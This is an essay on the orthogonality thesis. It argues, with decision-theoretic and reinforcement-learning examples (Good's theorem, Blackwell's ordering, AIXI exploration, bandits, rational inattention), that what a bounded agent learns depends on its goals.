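# How the goals of bounded agents affect what they learn about the world

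## The claim and the picture of an agent it challenges

The orthogonality thesis, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. On this view, a brilliant machine could want nothing except paperclips. The thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because it implies that intelligence alone does not guarantee that a system will want good things.

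Every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited computation, memory, attention or data and has to leave most facts about its surroundings unlearned. If its goals affect which facts it learns, then what it knows is not independent of what it wants. This is an objection to loosely summarizing the thesis as the claim that an agent could know everything and value anything.

### An agent as a world model plus a goal

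The standard picture divides an agent into a world model and a final goal. The world model is whatever in the agent lets it predict how its environment behaves and responds to its actions. Take a birdwatcher in a small town who wants, for its own sake, to see as many species as she can in a year. Her world model includes the reed beds, the hours when the herons feed and the bus to the estuary. Suppose her goal were replaced with a keen cyclist's goal of covering as many miles as possible before dark. On the standard picture, she would use the same knowledge to pursue the new goal. The bus would no longer matter to her, and the estuary would matter for its flat road and headwind, but none of her beliefs would have to change.

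Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, has a notation for this. A state *s* is a situation the agent can be in (at the reed beds, at dawn, in fog). An action *a* is something it can do there. The transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) are the chances that each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) scores each situation or action, and it stands for the goal: one point for each new species, say. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent does well if its policy makes the expected total of rewards large, where the total is usually

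*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In this notation, *P* describes the town, and *R* can be changed without changing *P*, so facts and goals look independent by definition. The dispute is about the birdwatcher's estimate of *P*, which she has built from the walks she happened to take. The notation doesn't guarantee that she would have reached the same estimate under a different *R*.

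Economists worked with a similar picture, and Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making, pointed out that it gives the actor's knowledge no separate role. Simon called behaviour "substantively rational" when it suits the actor's goals under the given conditions. On that definition, only the actor's goals and environment determine which behaviour is rational.

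### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its best-known wording: intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Nearly any level of intelligence could therefore, in principle, accompany nearly any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His definition does not include a stock of facts, and he remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully skilled in every domain.

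He also hedges by limiting the claim to what is logically possible, and he warns in a footnote that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. A very dim system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal. An agent might discard part of its goal if keeping that part took a lot of resources and the part was unlikely ever to matter. In both cases scarce resources limit which goals an agent can hold. The objection about bounded agents extends this reasoning to facts, since scarce resources also limit which facts an agent can hold.

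In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry that others have also edited, Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. "Tractable" excludes goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that reasoning in pursuit of the goal is no harder than working out which policies would achieve it. In support, he argues that if aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should have no special trouble either.

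Both versions draw on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who could not see how to get from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Yudkowsky says he needs only a weaker observation, that we can settle plain questions of fact without settling any question of value. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it is good to go outside. Bostrom uses Hume's related view that belief alone never motivates action. If that is right, it blocks the familiar argument that great intelligence would bring certain beliefs and those beliefs would compel certain motives. Bostrom adds that the thesis could survive even if Hume were wrong. Hume's view does not answer the bounded-agent objection, which concerns how goals affect knowledge rather than how knowledge affects goals.

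"Knows everything, values anything" is a stronger claim than either author makes. Bostrom claims that for nearly every level of intelligence and nearly every goal, some possible agent has both. He does not claim that all agents at a given level have the same world model. The slogan does imply this, because agents that know everything know the same things whatever they want. One could then replace an agent's goal and leave its world model unchanged. But this follows only because the agent already has every fact, which leaves nothing for its goal to select. If an agent has only some of the facts, the claim that its knowledge is independent of its goal needs a separate argument.

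The paperclip payment does not supply that argument. People offered a fortune for paperclips would start reading about steel wire, which shows what an agent could work out once it had a reason to, but not what it would have known anyway. Yudkowsky comes closer to the issue when he imagines a critic who expects a paperclip maximiser to neglect electromagnetism because it has no curiosity, and so to fall behind more curious agents. He answers that if electromagnetism helps with paperclips, a competent maximiser will realise this and study it. That is a good reply to the charge that an agent with narrow goals will have a narrow mind. But it assumes that the agent learns physics only because physics is useful for making paperclips, and the bounded-agent objection rests on the same assumption.

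Yudkowsky's clearest examples of agents that can take any goal are formulas for agents larger than their environments, with huge amounts of computing power. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computation, is a similar idealisation. He knows of no reason why bounded versions would exist for some goals and not for others. This is compatible with the objection about knowledge, which is that a bounded paperclip maximiser and a bounded happiness maximiser could both exist but would not know the same things.

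### The objection, step by step

1. Learning a fact, storing it and computing with it each cost something: time, energy, memory, or the chance to do something else.
2. A bounded agent cannot pay for every fact about its environment.
3. An agent that is good at achieving its goal pays for the facts that help it do so.
4. Which facts help differs from goal to goal.
5. So two equally capable agents in the same environment, with different goals, will come to know different things. What an agent knows depends in part on what it values.

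A small calculation shows how steps 3 and 4 work. Suppose a bittern, a shy marsh bird, is in the reed beds with probability 0.6 and at the lake with probability 0.4, and the birdwatcher has time to visit only one. Without more information, she picks the reed beds and sees the bird six times in ten. If she could read the log of local sightings, she would know which place to choose and would succeed every time, so the log is worth 0.4 of a sighting to her. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by its own goal if it learns something before acting. The same log is worth nothing to the cyclist, since he will ride past both places anyway. If seeing the log required a small fee, she would pay it and he would not.

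Step 2 is hard to deny when the agent is a person. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) quotes Simon's statement that the mind's capacity is very small compared with the problems it would have to solve to behave in an objectively rational way. A machine may have far more capacity, and step 2 loses some of its force as capacity grows, though it becomes false only when the agent has capacity for everything.

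Step 3 cannot mean that bounded agents choose what to learn in the best possible way, because working out the value of every possible fact beforehand would itself use up the budget. Callebaut makes a similar point against economists who treat Simon's theory of limited reasoners as ordinary optimisation with a few costs added. He notes that in most natural situations optimisation is out of computational reach. Simon proposed instead that people "satisfice": they search until they find an option that meets their aspiration level, and then stop. A satisficer's knowledge still depends on what it wants, because the aspiration level decides when the search ends, but it may well have missed the most useful facts. Step 3 can therefore hold of real agents only if it means that, over time, an agent's learning tends towards what serves its goals, whether through deliberate choice, habit or the process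 that shaped the agent. A weaker tendency would also weaken the conclusion in step 5.

Step 4 is true of the bittern but less obviously true of arithmetic. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal. Some knowledge may also help with almost any goal. If this is true of reading, counting and predicting other people, then agents with very different goals will have much of the same knowledge, with only minor differences. An agent can also have knowledge that it learned for an earlier goal rather than its present one. If the birdwatcher drove a taxi for twenty years, she knows the one-way system because she needed it for that job.

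### Attention, exploration and representation

Step 3 covers several different processes under the single word "pay".

One way goals affect what an agent learns is through attention, the agent's selection among the data already reaching it. Suppose a birdwatcher and a cyclist go down the same lane at the same hour. The birdwatcher notices a warbler in the hedge and the cyclist notices gravel on the bend, although both could hear the warbler and see the gravel.

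Exploration is different because it determines which data the agent gets. The birdwatcher is at the reed beds most mornings and has never gone up the hill road to the quarry. Even with perfect memory and unlimited attention, she would not know what the quarry looks like. An agent that learns only from its own experience gets direct evidence about *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) only for the actions it has tried in the states it has visited. Those depend on its policy, which it has shaped to suit *R*, so its goal affects which data it can learn from.

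Representation concerns the form in which an agent stores what it has taken in, and above all which differences it preserves. The birdwatcher has walked along Mill Street and Station Road hundreds of times and thinks of both as streets with sparrows. The cyclist could tell her which is steeper, but she doesn't remember a difference, even though she has climbed both.

Extra resources do not relieve all three limits equally. More memory would let the birdwatcher keep the two streets apart, and more processing power would let her hear the warbler and see the gravel at once. But to learn about the quarry, she would need to go there or meet someone who has been there. An agent with enormous computing power and little experience could therefore have a world model strongly shaped by its goals, if those goals determined where it went.

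### Missing answers and wrong answers

Two agents' knowledge can differ mildly or seriously. The difference is mild when they can answer different questions. The birdwatcher says she doesn't know the gradient of Station Road, and the cyclist says he knows nothing about bitterns. They never contradict each other, and they could pool what they know. The difference is serious when they answer the same question differently, and at least one of them is wrong.

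The five steps support only the mild kind of difference. Nothing in them implies that the birdwatcher's beliefs about birds, or the cyclist's about roads, are less accurate. Yudkowsky's weather example is consistent with this, because whether it is sunny has the same answer for everybody, and a person's goals affect only whether she checks.

Inferring false beliefs from an agent's goals requires a further premise, for instance that a bounded agent saves effort by keeping crude approximations wherever errors would do it little harm. The birdwatcher may falsely believe that every street in the town centre runs two ways, and the mistake will never affect her because she does not drive. A cyclist with the same belief would quickly discover the mistake. The premise is plausible, but an agent could save effort equally well by forming no belief on the question. Whether bounded agents do form such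 false beliefs, and how often, is a separate question from whether they have gaps in their knowledge.

### Two early statements

The idea that a limited creature's environment depends on its goals is much older than the debate about AI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon tried to build the limits of the choosing organism into the definition of rational choice. He left the environment to a sequel, published in *Psychological Review* in 1956, in which he imagines a simple animal searching for food on a surface, able to see only a circle around itself. While setting up the model, he remarks that what we call the environment will depend on the organism's needs, drives or goals, and on its perceptual apparatus.

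In context, Simon's remark is advice to the scientist, who needs to describe only the features of the world that matter to this particular animal. He was not claiming that the animal believes what it wants to be true. The animal sees accurately within its circle of vision. Its hunger determines which features of the surface are worth describing, and the effort of searching keeps it from seeing most of the surface.

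Teppo Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, nevertheless say that Simon neglects the organism. On their reading, he treats the environment as an objective landscape, of which the animal captures a small but accurate picture, and ignores how much perception depends on the perceiver's nature. They go further, citing work that suggests evolution favors useful perception more than true perception. The criticism is partly fair to Simon's model, in which what the animal sees inside its circle does not depend on what it wants. But it fits poorly with his remark about needs and goals, which already defines the relevant environment relative to the organism. The bounded-agent objection requires only that the environment contain more than the agent can learn, not their stronger view that there is no objective environment to compare perceptions with.

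Simon's position also shows that one can believe knowledge depends on goals and still strictly separate facts from values. Callebaut reports Simon's 1983 view that reason is wholly instrumental. It can help us reach our goals but cannot tell us which goals to have, so anyone reasoning about what to do must supply values and facts as separate inputs. This is close to the Humean position that Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw on.

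In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued against the doctrine that one ought to believe all the logical consequences of one's beliefs. Under that doctrine, anyone who believes that it is raining would also have to believe that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, that it is raining or the moon is made of chalk, and so on without end. Harman opposed it with a principle he called Clutter Avoidance: "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains his reasoning that cognitive resources are limited and one ought not to waste them on forming and keeping trivial beliefs. It adds that many epistemologists have been inclined to accept the principle or something like it.

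Harman's clutter principle forbids trivialities but does not mention interests, though people sometimes read them into it. His Interest Condition adds that people should take on a new belief only if they care about the answer to the question it settles. Together the two principles come close to steps 1 to 3 of the objection. But they are about how people ought to reason, whereas the objection is a prediction about what capable agents will know. Harman's interests also cover more than the aims a reward function would normally score, because a person can be interested in a question purely out of curiosity. Like Simon, he gives no reason to expect false beliefs, since the trivial consequences he tells us to leave alone are true whenever the beliefs they follow from are true.

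Harman also drew a distinction that blunts the objection somewhat. In a chapter of *Change in view* that Cambridge University Press reprinted in 2008, he treats explicit belief as all or nothing, since a representation is either in memory or it is not. Implicit belief comes in degrees, according to how easily and automatically one can infer something from what one believes explicitly. An agent may therefore be able to produce a fact it never stored. Nobody keeps in memory that 4,317 is larger than 4,316, but nearly everybody can say so at once. The birdwatcher may never have formed a belief about which of her two streets is steeper, but she may be able to infer it from remembering that she reaches the top of one of them out of breath. Her goals have shaped what she stores, but how far they limit what she can work out depends on what else she has stored and how much inference she can do. A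 machine that can do a great deal of inference could work out far more than its goals led it to store.

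## Theory of agents with unlimited computation

An agent with unlimited computation and memory would draw every conclusion that its experience supports and never forget one. If limits on thinking and memory were the only reason that goals affect knowledge, two such agents in the same town would end up with the same world model, even if one wanted to find birds and the other wanted to cover miles. Whether they would depends on how they get their data, because even an agent with unlimited computation may have to give something up to find out what lies at the end of a road.

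### Free information helps every goal

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse called Eclipse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The bettor can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that and many other facts. Ayer argued that a leading theory of probability counted both numbers as correct, and so could not explain the preference. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short theorem. It shows that an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value it places on the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and names several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper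 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The agent chooses among acts *A*ⱼ. It is unsure which of several hypotheses *H*ᵢ is true, and *u*ᵢⱼ is the value it places on taking *A*ⱼ when *H*ᵢ holds. The observation has possible outcomes *E*ₖ. Define

*f*(*j*, *k*) = Σᵢ *P*(*H*ᵢ) *P*(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ

which is the part of act *A*ⱼ's expected utility that comes from cases where the outcome is *E*ₖ. An agent that doesn't look has to settle on one act for all outcomes, so the best it can expect is

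maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

An agent that looks can choose a separate act for each outcome, and it expects

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*).

For every outcome, the best act does at least as well as the act the agent would have chosen without looking. This also holds for the sum over outcomes, so the agent never expects to do worse by looking. In the bittern example, the agent expects 0.6 sightings without the log and 1 with it.

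The proof works for any values *u*ᵢⱼ, so almost no goal gives an agent a reason to turn down free information. This is the best formal support for the idea that unlimited agents would all know the same things. Good also counted consulting one's own records as an observation, so an agent should use everything it already has if consulting it is free, which it isn't for an agent with limited attention and memory.

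But Good proved only that an agent expects to do no worse by learning a free fact. It expects to do equally well either way when one act is best under every outcome, as it is for the cyclist deciding whether to read the log. So an agent doesn't have to learn facts that could not change its choices. In practice, though, an agent is rarely certain that a fact could never matter, and even a tiny chance that it might makes learning it better than ignoring it.

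The theorem also assumes that only the act and the true hypothesis affect the agent's utility, and that looking at the evidence doesn't change what the acts would achieve. Someone who wants to be surprised by the end of a novel does worse if she learns the ending, even for free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines its presuppositions. Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply, that learning has a hidden cost in such cases and they are no longer exceptions once we count it. Either way, an agent whose final goal includes not knowing something will stay ignorant of it, however much computing power it has.

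### Choosing between sources of information

Good compared gathering evidence with not gathering it, but agents often have to choose between sources of evidence. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when that choice depends on the agent's goals. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, built on earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He defined one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the other are also achievable with it. He connected this to a relation between experiments that does not involve decisions. Economists now call one experiment a "garbling" of another if adding random noise to the other's results could produce results exactly like its own. Blackwell proved that an experiment is always at least as informative as its garblings, but he could prove the converse only when there are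 two possible states of the world. Others proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. In the modern wording of *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), one source dominates another if and only if every decision maker prefers it.

In an example from the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), two states are equally likely and a signal points to the true one with probability 3/4. Two independent readings of the signal are at least as useful as one for any goal, because an agent could always ignore the second. But the second reading is worthless to an agent that scores one point for guessing the state correctly and zero otherwise. With one reading, it is right with probability 3/4. With two, it is right whenever both point to the true state (probability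 9/16) and half the time when they disagree (probability 6/16), which again totals 3/4.

An agent with a different goal gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 4 for a wrong one, and may decline to guess. It should guess only if it is more than 80% sure. One reading makes it 75% sure, so it declines and gains nothing. Two readings that agree make it 90% sure, and this happens five times in eight, so its expected gain from two readings is 5/8 × (0.9 − 0.4) ≈ 0.31. If readings did not reduce the payoff, neither agent would refuse a second one. If each reading reduced it by 0.1, the cautious agent would take two, while the agent that only wants to be right would take one.

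Many pairs of sources have no ranking that holds for every goal, which is why *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding". In an exercise in the textbook, two agents facing three equally likely states rank a pair of signals in opposite ways. For example, suppose tomorrow will bring fog, a gale or clear weather to the birdwatcher's town. She should go to the estuary unless there is fog, and the cyclist should take the coast road unless there is a gale. She would prefer a forecast that covers only whether there will be fog, and the cyclist would prefer one that covers only whether there will be a gale.

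| | No forecast | Fog forecast | Gale forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the birdwatcher chooses correctly | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Chance that the cyclist chooses correctly | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The gale forecast gives the birdwatcher information about the weather but does not help her choose. If each of them can get only one forecast, they will learn different things, and thinking faster would not change that.

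A source that reveals the state exactly is at the top of Blackwell's order. Every other source is a garbling of it, so every agent, whatever its goal, values it at least as highly as any other source. Agents with different goals can disagree about which source is best only when none of the available sources reveals the state exactly.

### AIXI

The birdwatcher and the cyclist each face a single choice with a short list of possible states. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI for a much harder problem, in which the agent interacts with an unknown environment indefinitely. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

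AIXI considers every computable environment, roughly every world whose behaviour a computer program could generate. It gives each environment *ν* a starting weight *w*(*ν*) greater than zero, and predicts with the weighted mixture

*ξ*(*e* | *a*) = Σ *w*(*ν*) *ν*(*e* | *a*)

where the sum runs over all the environments, and *ν*(*e* | *a*) is the probability of the percepts *e* in environment *ν* if the agent takes the actions *a*. A standard choice is *w*(*ν*) = 2^(−*K*(*ν*)), where *K*(*ν*) is the length of the shortest program that describes *ν*, so simpler worlds start with more weight. After a history *h* of actions and percepts, the weight on *ν* becomes *w*(*ν*) *ν*(*h*) / *ξ*(*h*). Environments that predicted the history well gain weight and the others lose it. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture.

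AIXI has unlimited computation, so if its knowledge depends on its goal, a shortage of computation can't be the cause. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no finite computation can approximate AIXI, although one can approximate a version that is within a small margin of optimal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environments, points out that AIXI is outside its environment and has to be larger than it.

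The goal has no effect on how AIXI interprets evidence. The updating rule uses only the history and the starting weights, and it treats the reward as one more part of the percept to predict. AIXI uses maximisation only to choose actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions a "twin sister" of AIXI that uses the same mixture but tries to get as little reward as possible. Given the same recorded history, the twins would have the same beliefs despite their opposite goals. AIXI is the purest form of the standard picture of an agent as a world model with an interchangeable goal.

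### The data come from the agent's own actions

The twins would not have the same history, however, because they would choose different actions.

In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which Hutter extended to make AIXI, a predictor with unlimited computation gains knowledge that does not depend on goals. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence using a mixture over programs that could have produced the sequence. Its predictions do not alter the sequence, so someone who uses it to bet on the next symbol and someone who uses it to write music see the same data. For any computable sequence of zeros and ones, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Orseau (2013), in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, attributes the new difficulties with AIXI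 to its being active, while a sequence predictor is passive.

If two environments give the same probability to everything the agent has experienced so far, the updating rule has multiplied their weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights stays what it was at the start. Suppose two versions of the town are identical except that the quarry is dry in one and flooded in the other. A birdwatcher who never goes up the hill road will always give the two versions the odds she started with.

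Leike and Hutter describe AIXI as learning to predict its environment only "on policy". Its estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value with probability 1, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take have no such guarantee.

The quarry is an extreme case, because by assumption nothing else in the town bears on whether it is flooded. Usually other facts do, and an agent that favours simple worlds could learn a lot about the quarry from the water level in nearby wells or from last month's rain. Unlimited computation lets the agent work out everything that its experience implies about places it has never visited. Goals therefore affect AIXI's knowledge only where the world is so irregular that AIXI has to go and look.

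### Why an optimal agent can stop exploring

AIXI values future reward, so it sometimes explores, taking an unpromising action when what it may learn is valuable enough. Hutter conjectured that this would be enough for AIXI to do as well as possible, on average and in the long run, in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with fixed starting weights can do this. The key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

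Lattimore and Hutter found that any agent, Bayesian or not and however much it can compute, fails to end up doing as well as possible in some environment. Their argument uses an agent with two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives nothing. To end up doing as well as possible there, the agent must, after some time *T*, never again choose down for a long stretch. The second environment is identical until *T*, but after that a long enough unbroken run of down raises the reward for every further choice of down to 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments, and in the second it falls at least 0.25 short of the best possible value from then on.

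A weaker standard requires only that an agent's average shortfall shrink to zero, which lets it keep exploring at ever longer intervals. Lattimore and Hutter added bursts of exploration to an agent similar to AIXI, and the resulting agent, which is incomputable, meets this standard under the usual discounting. They also proved that no agent can meet even this weaker standard under a particular discounting rule that makes it look further ahead as it ages.

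Extra exploration is not obviously an improvement either. Leike and Hutter object that an agent of this kind has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it cannot escape, since it then has no better option. AIXI is right, by its own estimate, to stop exploring when it does. Orseau also designed agents that explore more because they seek knowledge instead of reward. Another way around the problem is to explore before anyone has named a goal, but this has its own drawbacks.

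How soon AIXI stops depends partly on its starting weights. For any computable policy *π* and any small number *ε*, Leike and Hutter constructed weights that make AIXI stick to *π* for as long as it expects *π* to earn more than *ε*. They did this by adding an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows *π*, but pays nothing forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome "hell" and give it 1/*ε* times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Then:

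1. While the agent follows *π*, both parts of the new mixture predict the same things, so the odds of hell never change.
2. If the agent deviates, hell pays 0 and the ordinary mixture pays at most 1, so deviating is worth at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*).
3. That is less than *ε*, so the agent stays with *π*.

With *ε* = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that leaving its routine leads to hell, and it stays with any routine worth more than 0.1. If this belief is false, it never finds out. A prediction routine that gets one bit in three right would keep it from trying anything else, even though random guessing would do better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not include the mixture.

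In this example the weights keep the agent from exploring, but the goal still matters. With the same weights, the twin that wants as little reward as possible would expect more than *ε* from following *π* forever and less than *ε* from deviating at once, so following *π* forever cannot be its best plan. It therefore has a reason to deviate, and when it does, it will learn whether hell is real.

Leike and Hutter call weights like these unnatural, but they know of no accepted account of which weights are natural. The choice hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictor, because a different programming language changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, whereas AIXI can keep a bad starting assumption forever. But in environments where the agent can always get back to where it was, its reward approaches the best possible if it also looks ever further ahead. Even then it may not learn everything,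 because it can collect all the reward without knowing the parts of the world that don't affect reward.

### A two-armed example

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows the same effect in pricing. It treats a seller choosing between prices as a gambler choosing between the arms of a slot machine, or "bandit". The seller gets information about demand from a price only by charging it. The paper shows that a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand.

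Consider a simple bandit problem with two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. There is a 0.1 probability that arm B always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives 0. The agent knows all this, has unlimited computation, and discounts later rewards by a factor of *γ* per step. It can find out which kind of arm B is by pulling it once.

If the agent always pulls A, it gets 0.5/(1 − *γ*) in total. If it tries B once, then one time in ten it gets 1 forever, and nine times in ten it gets 0 and goes back to A. Its expected total is (0.1 + 0.45*γ*)/(1 − *γ*). Trying B is therefore worthwhile only if

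0.1 + 0.45*γ* ≥ 0.5

which means that *γ* must be at least about 0.89. With *γ* = 0.95 the left side is about 0.53, so the agent tries B and learns what it pays. With *γ* = 0.8 it is 0.46, so the agent pulls A. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, so it faces the same choice with the same beliefs at the next step, and pulls A forever. If B was in fact the good arm, the agent earns half of what it could have earned, at every step, and never knows.

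Another agent with the same beliefs and the same *γ* of 0.8, but which values B's prize at 3, does try B. Its condition is 0.3 + 0.45*γ* ≥ 0.5, which lowers the threshold to about 0.44. After one step this agent knows what B pays, while the first agent never finds out. Both have unlimited computing power and started with identical beliefs, so the difference in what they learn comes only from their goals. At a prize of 5, even an agent that cared only about the next payment would be willing to try B. At a prize of 0.5 or less, no *γ* below 1 is high enough, because even good news about B would not make the agent prefer it to A.

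The agent that never tries B does not learn whether B is good, but it is not mistaken, because it believes that B is good with probability 0.1, and if it faced many such machines, B would be good in about one in ten of them.

The difference arises entirely because learning about B requires giving up reward. For the agent that values B's prize at 1, pulling B once gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.1, a loss of 0.4. The knowledge is worth 0.05*γ*/(1 − *γ*), since one time in ten it adds 0.5 to every later payment. With *γ* = 0.8 this is 0.2, less than the loss. If a screen beside the machine showed what B would pay, the agents could learn this without any loss, and by Good's theorem both would want to look. They would then know the same things about B but still have different goals. So knowledge is independent of goals only if agents can get information without giving up reward and have unlimited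 computation. Even then, an agent that valued B's prize at 0.4 would have no reason to look at the screen or to avoid it.

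## Theory of agents with limited attention and memory

By Good's theorem, agents with unlimited computation have no reason to turn down free information, whatever their goals. Unlike them, an agent with limited attention or memory has to drop one fact to make room for another, even when every fact is free to read.

### Two facts and room for one

Each morning a noticeboard in a market town shows whether it will rain and whether the price of wheat will go up. The board is always right, each answer is yes half the time, and the two are unrelated. Each answer is therefore one bit of information, and the board shows two bits a day. A farmer and a trader both walk past it, but each can remember only one bit. The farmer scores a point for being right about rain, and the trader for being right about the price.

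| What the agent stores | Chance of being right about rain | Chance of being right about price |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1/2 |
| Price | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whether the two answers match | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The farmer uses one bit of memory to store the answer about rain, and the trader uses one bit to store the answer about price. Each is always right about their own question and right half the time about the other's. They are equally capable, since they have equal memories, hold the same amount of information and do equally well by their own goals. But if they swapped goals at noon, both would drop from a perfect score to chance for the rest of the day. Storing whether the two answers match would also use one bit, but it would help neither of them.

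Neither is mistaken. The farmer, if someone asks him about the price, says it is fifty-fifty, which is correct given what he remembers.

Suppose the farmer can now store a second bit. Storing the price would not raise his score, so he leaves the extra memory empty if using it carries any penalty, and is indifferent if it carries none. Now suppose he also sells a little grain and gets a tenth of a point for being right about the price. Storing the price raises his chance of being right from 1/2 to 1, which is worth 0.05 points a day, so he stores it if the penalty is less than that. As the penalty falls, the farmer and the trader come to know more of the same facts, until they might differ only on facts that are useless to one of them.

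The example exaggerates the difference by making the two facts unrelated. Suppose that rain and rising prices go together nine days in ten. A farmer who knows this and stores only the rain can correctly guess whether prices are rising nine times in ten, and the trader can do the same for rain. They still store different bits, but each is now only ten percentage points less accurate than the other on the other's subject, instead of fifty. Facts about a real town are seldom completely unrelated, so this smaller difference is more usual.

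### Rational inattention

Attention can be partial, so people can read a board carelessly and still get it right most of the time. The economist Christopher Sims modelled this in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) by letting people's actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity, in Claude Shannon's information-theoretic sense. He wanted to explain why prices and spending respond so slowly to news. His model limits how much information people can process, not what they can find out. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, by Jung, Kim and colleagues, applies the same limit to people processing freely available information.

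Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the probabilities *p* of the possible answers, or 1 bit for a fifty-fifty question. The mutual information between the state of the world and the agent's action is the uncertainty about the state minus the average uncertainty left after seeing only the action. If rain is a fifty-fifty question and the farmer acts correctly 80% of the time in either weather, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so his action carries 0.28 bits about the weather.

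Let *μ*(*s*) be the probability of state *s* before the agent looks, *u*(*a*, *s*) the payoff of action *a* in that state, and *I* the mutual information. The agent chooses the probabilities *P*(*a* | *s*) of taking each action in each state so as to maximise

Σ *μ*(*s*) *P*(*a* | *s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) − *λI*

where the sum runs over states and actions, and *λ* is the price of one bit. Signals do not appear in the formula because an agent would never pay to tell two signals apart and then do the same thing after both. The price can stand for many things. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), which applies the idea to a manager, treats it as what the manager's attention would be worth on other tasks.

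In 2015 Matějka and McKay worked out the solution for an agent with a finite list of actions:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = *P*(*a*) 2^(*u*(*a*, *s*)/*λ*) / Σ *P*(*b*) 2^(*u*(*b*, *s*)/*λ*)

Here *P*(*a*) is how often the agent takes action *a* overall, and the sum runs over all actions *b*. The agent chooses partly at random but is more likely to take an action in states where that action brings a higher reward. Economists had long used "logit" formulas like this one to describe households' choices.

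For the farmer, who is equally likely to guess rain or no rain overall, the chance of being right about rain is 2^(1/*λ*) / (2^(1/*λ*) + 1).

| Price of a bit, in points | Farmer right about rain | Bits he takes in about rain | Farmer right about price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.28 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.68 | 50% |

The last column stays at 50% however small *λ* gets, because the agent's payoff *u* does not depend on the price of wheat. The formula therefore gives the same probabilities for any two states that differ only in that price. Attention to the price would raise *λI* without changing his expected payoff.

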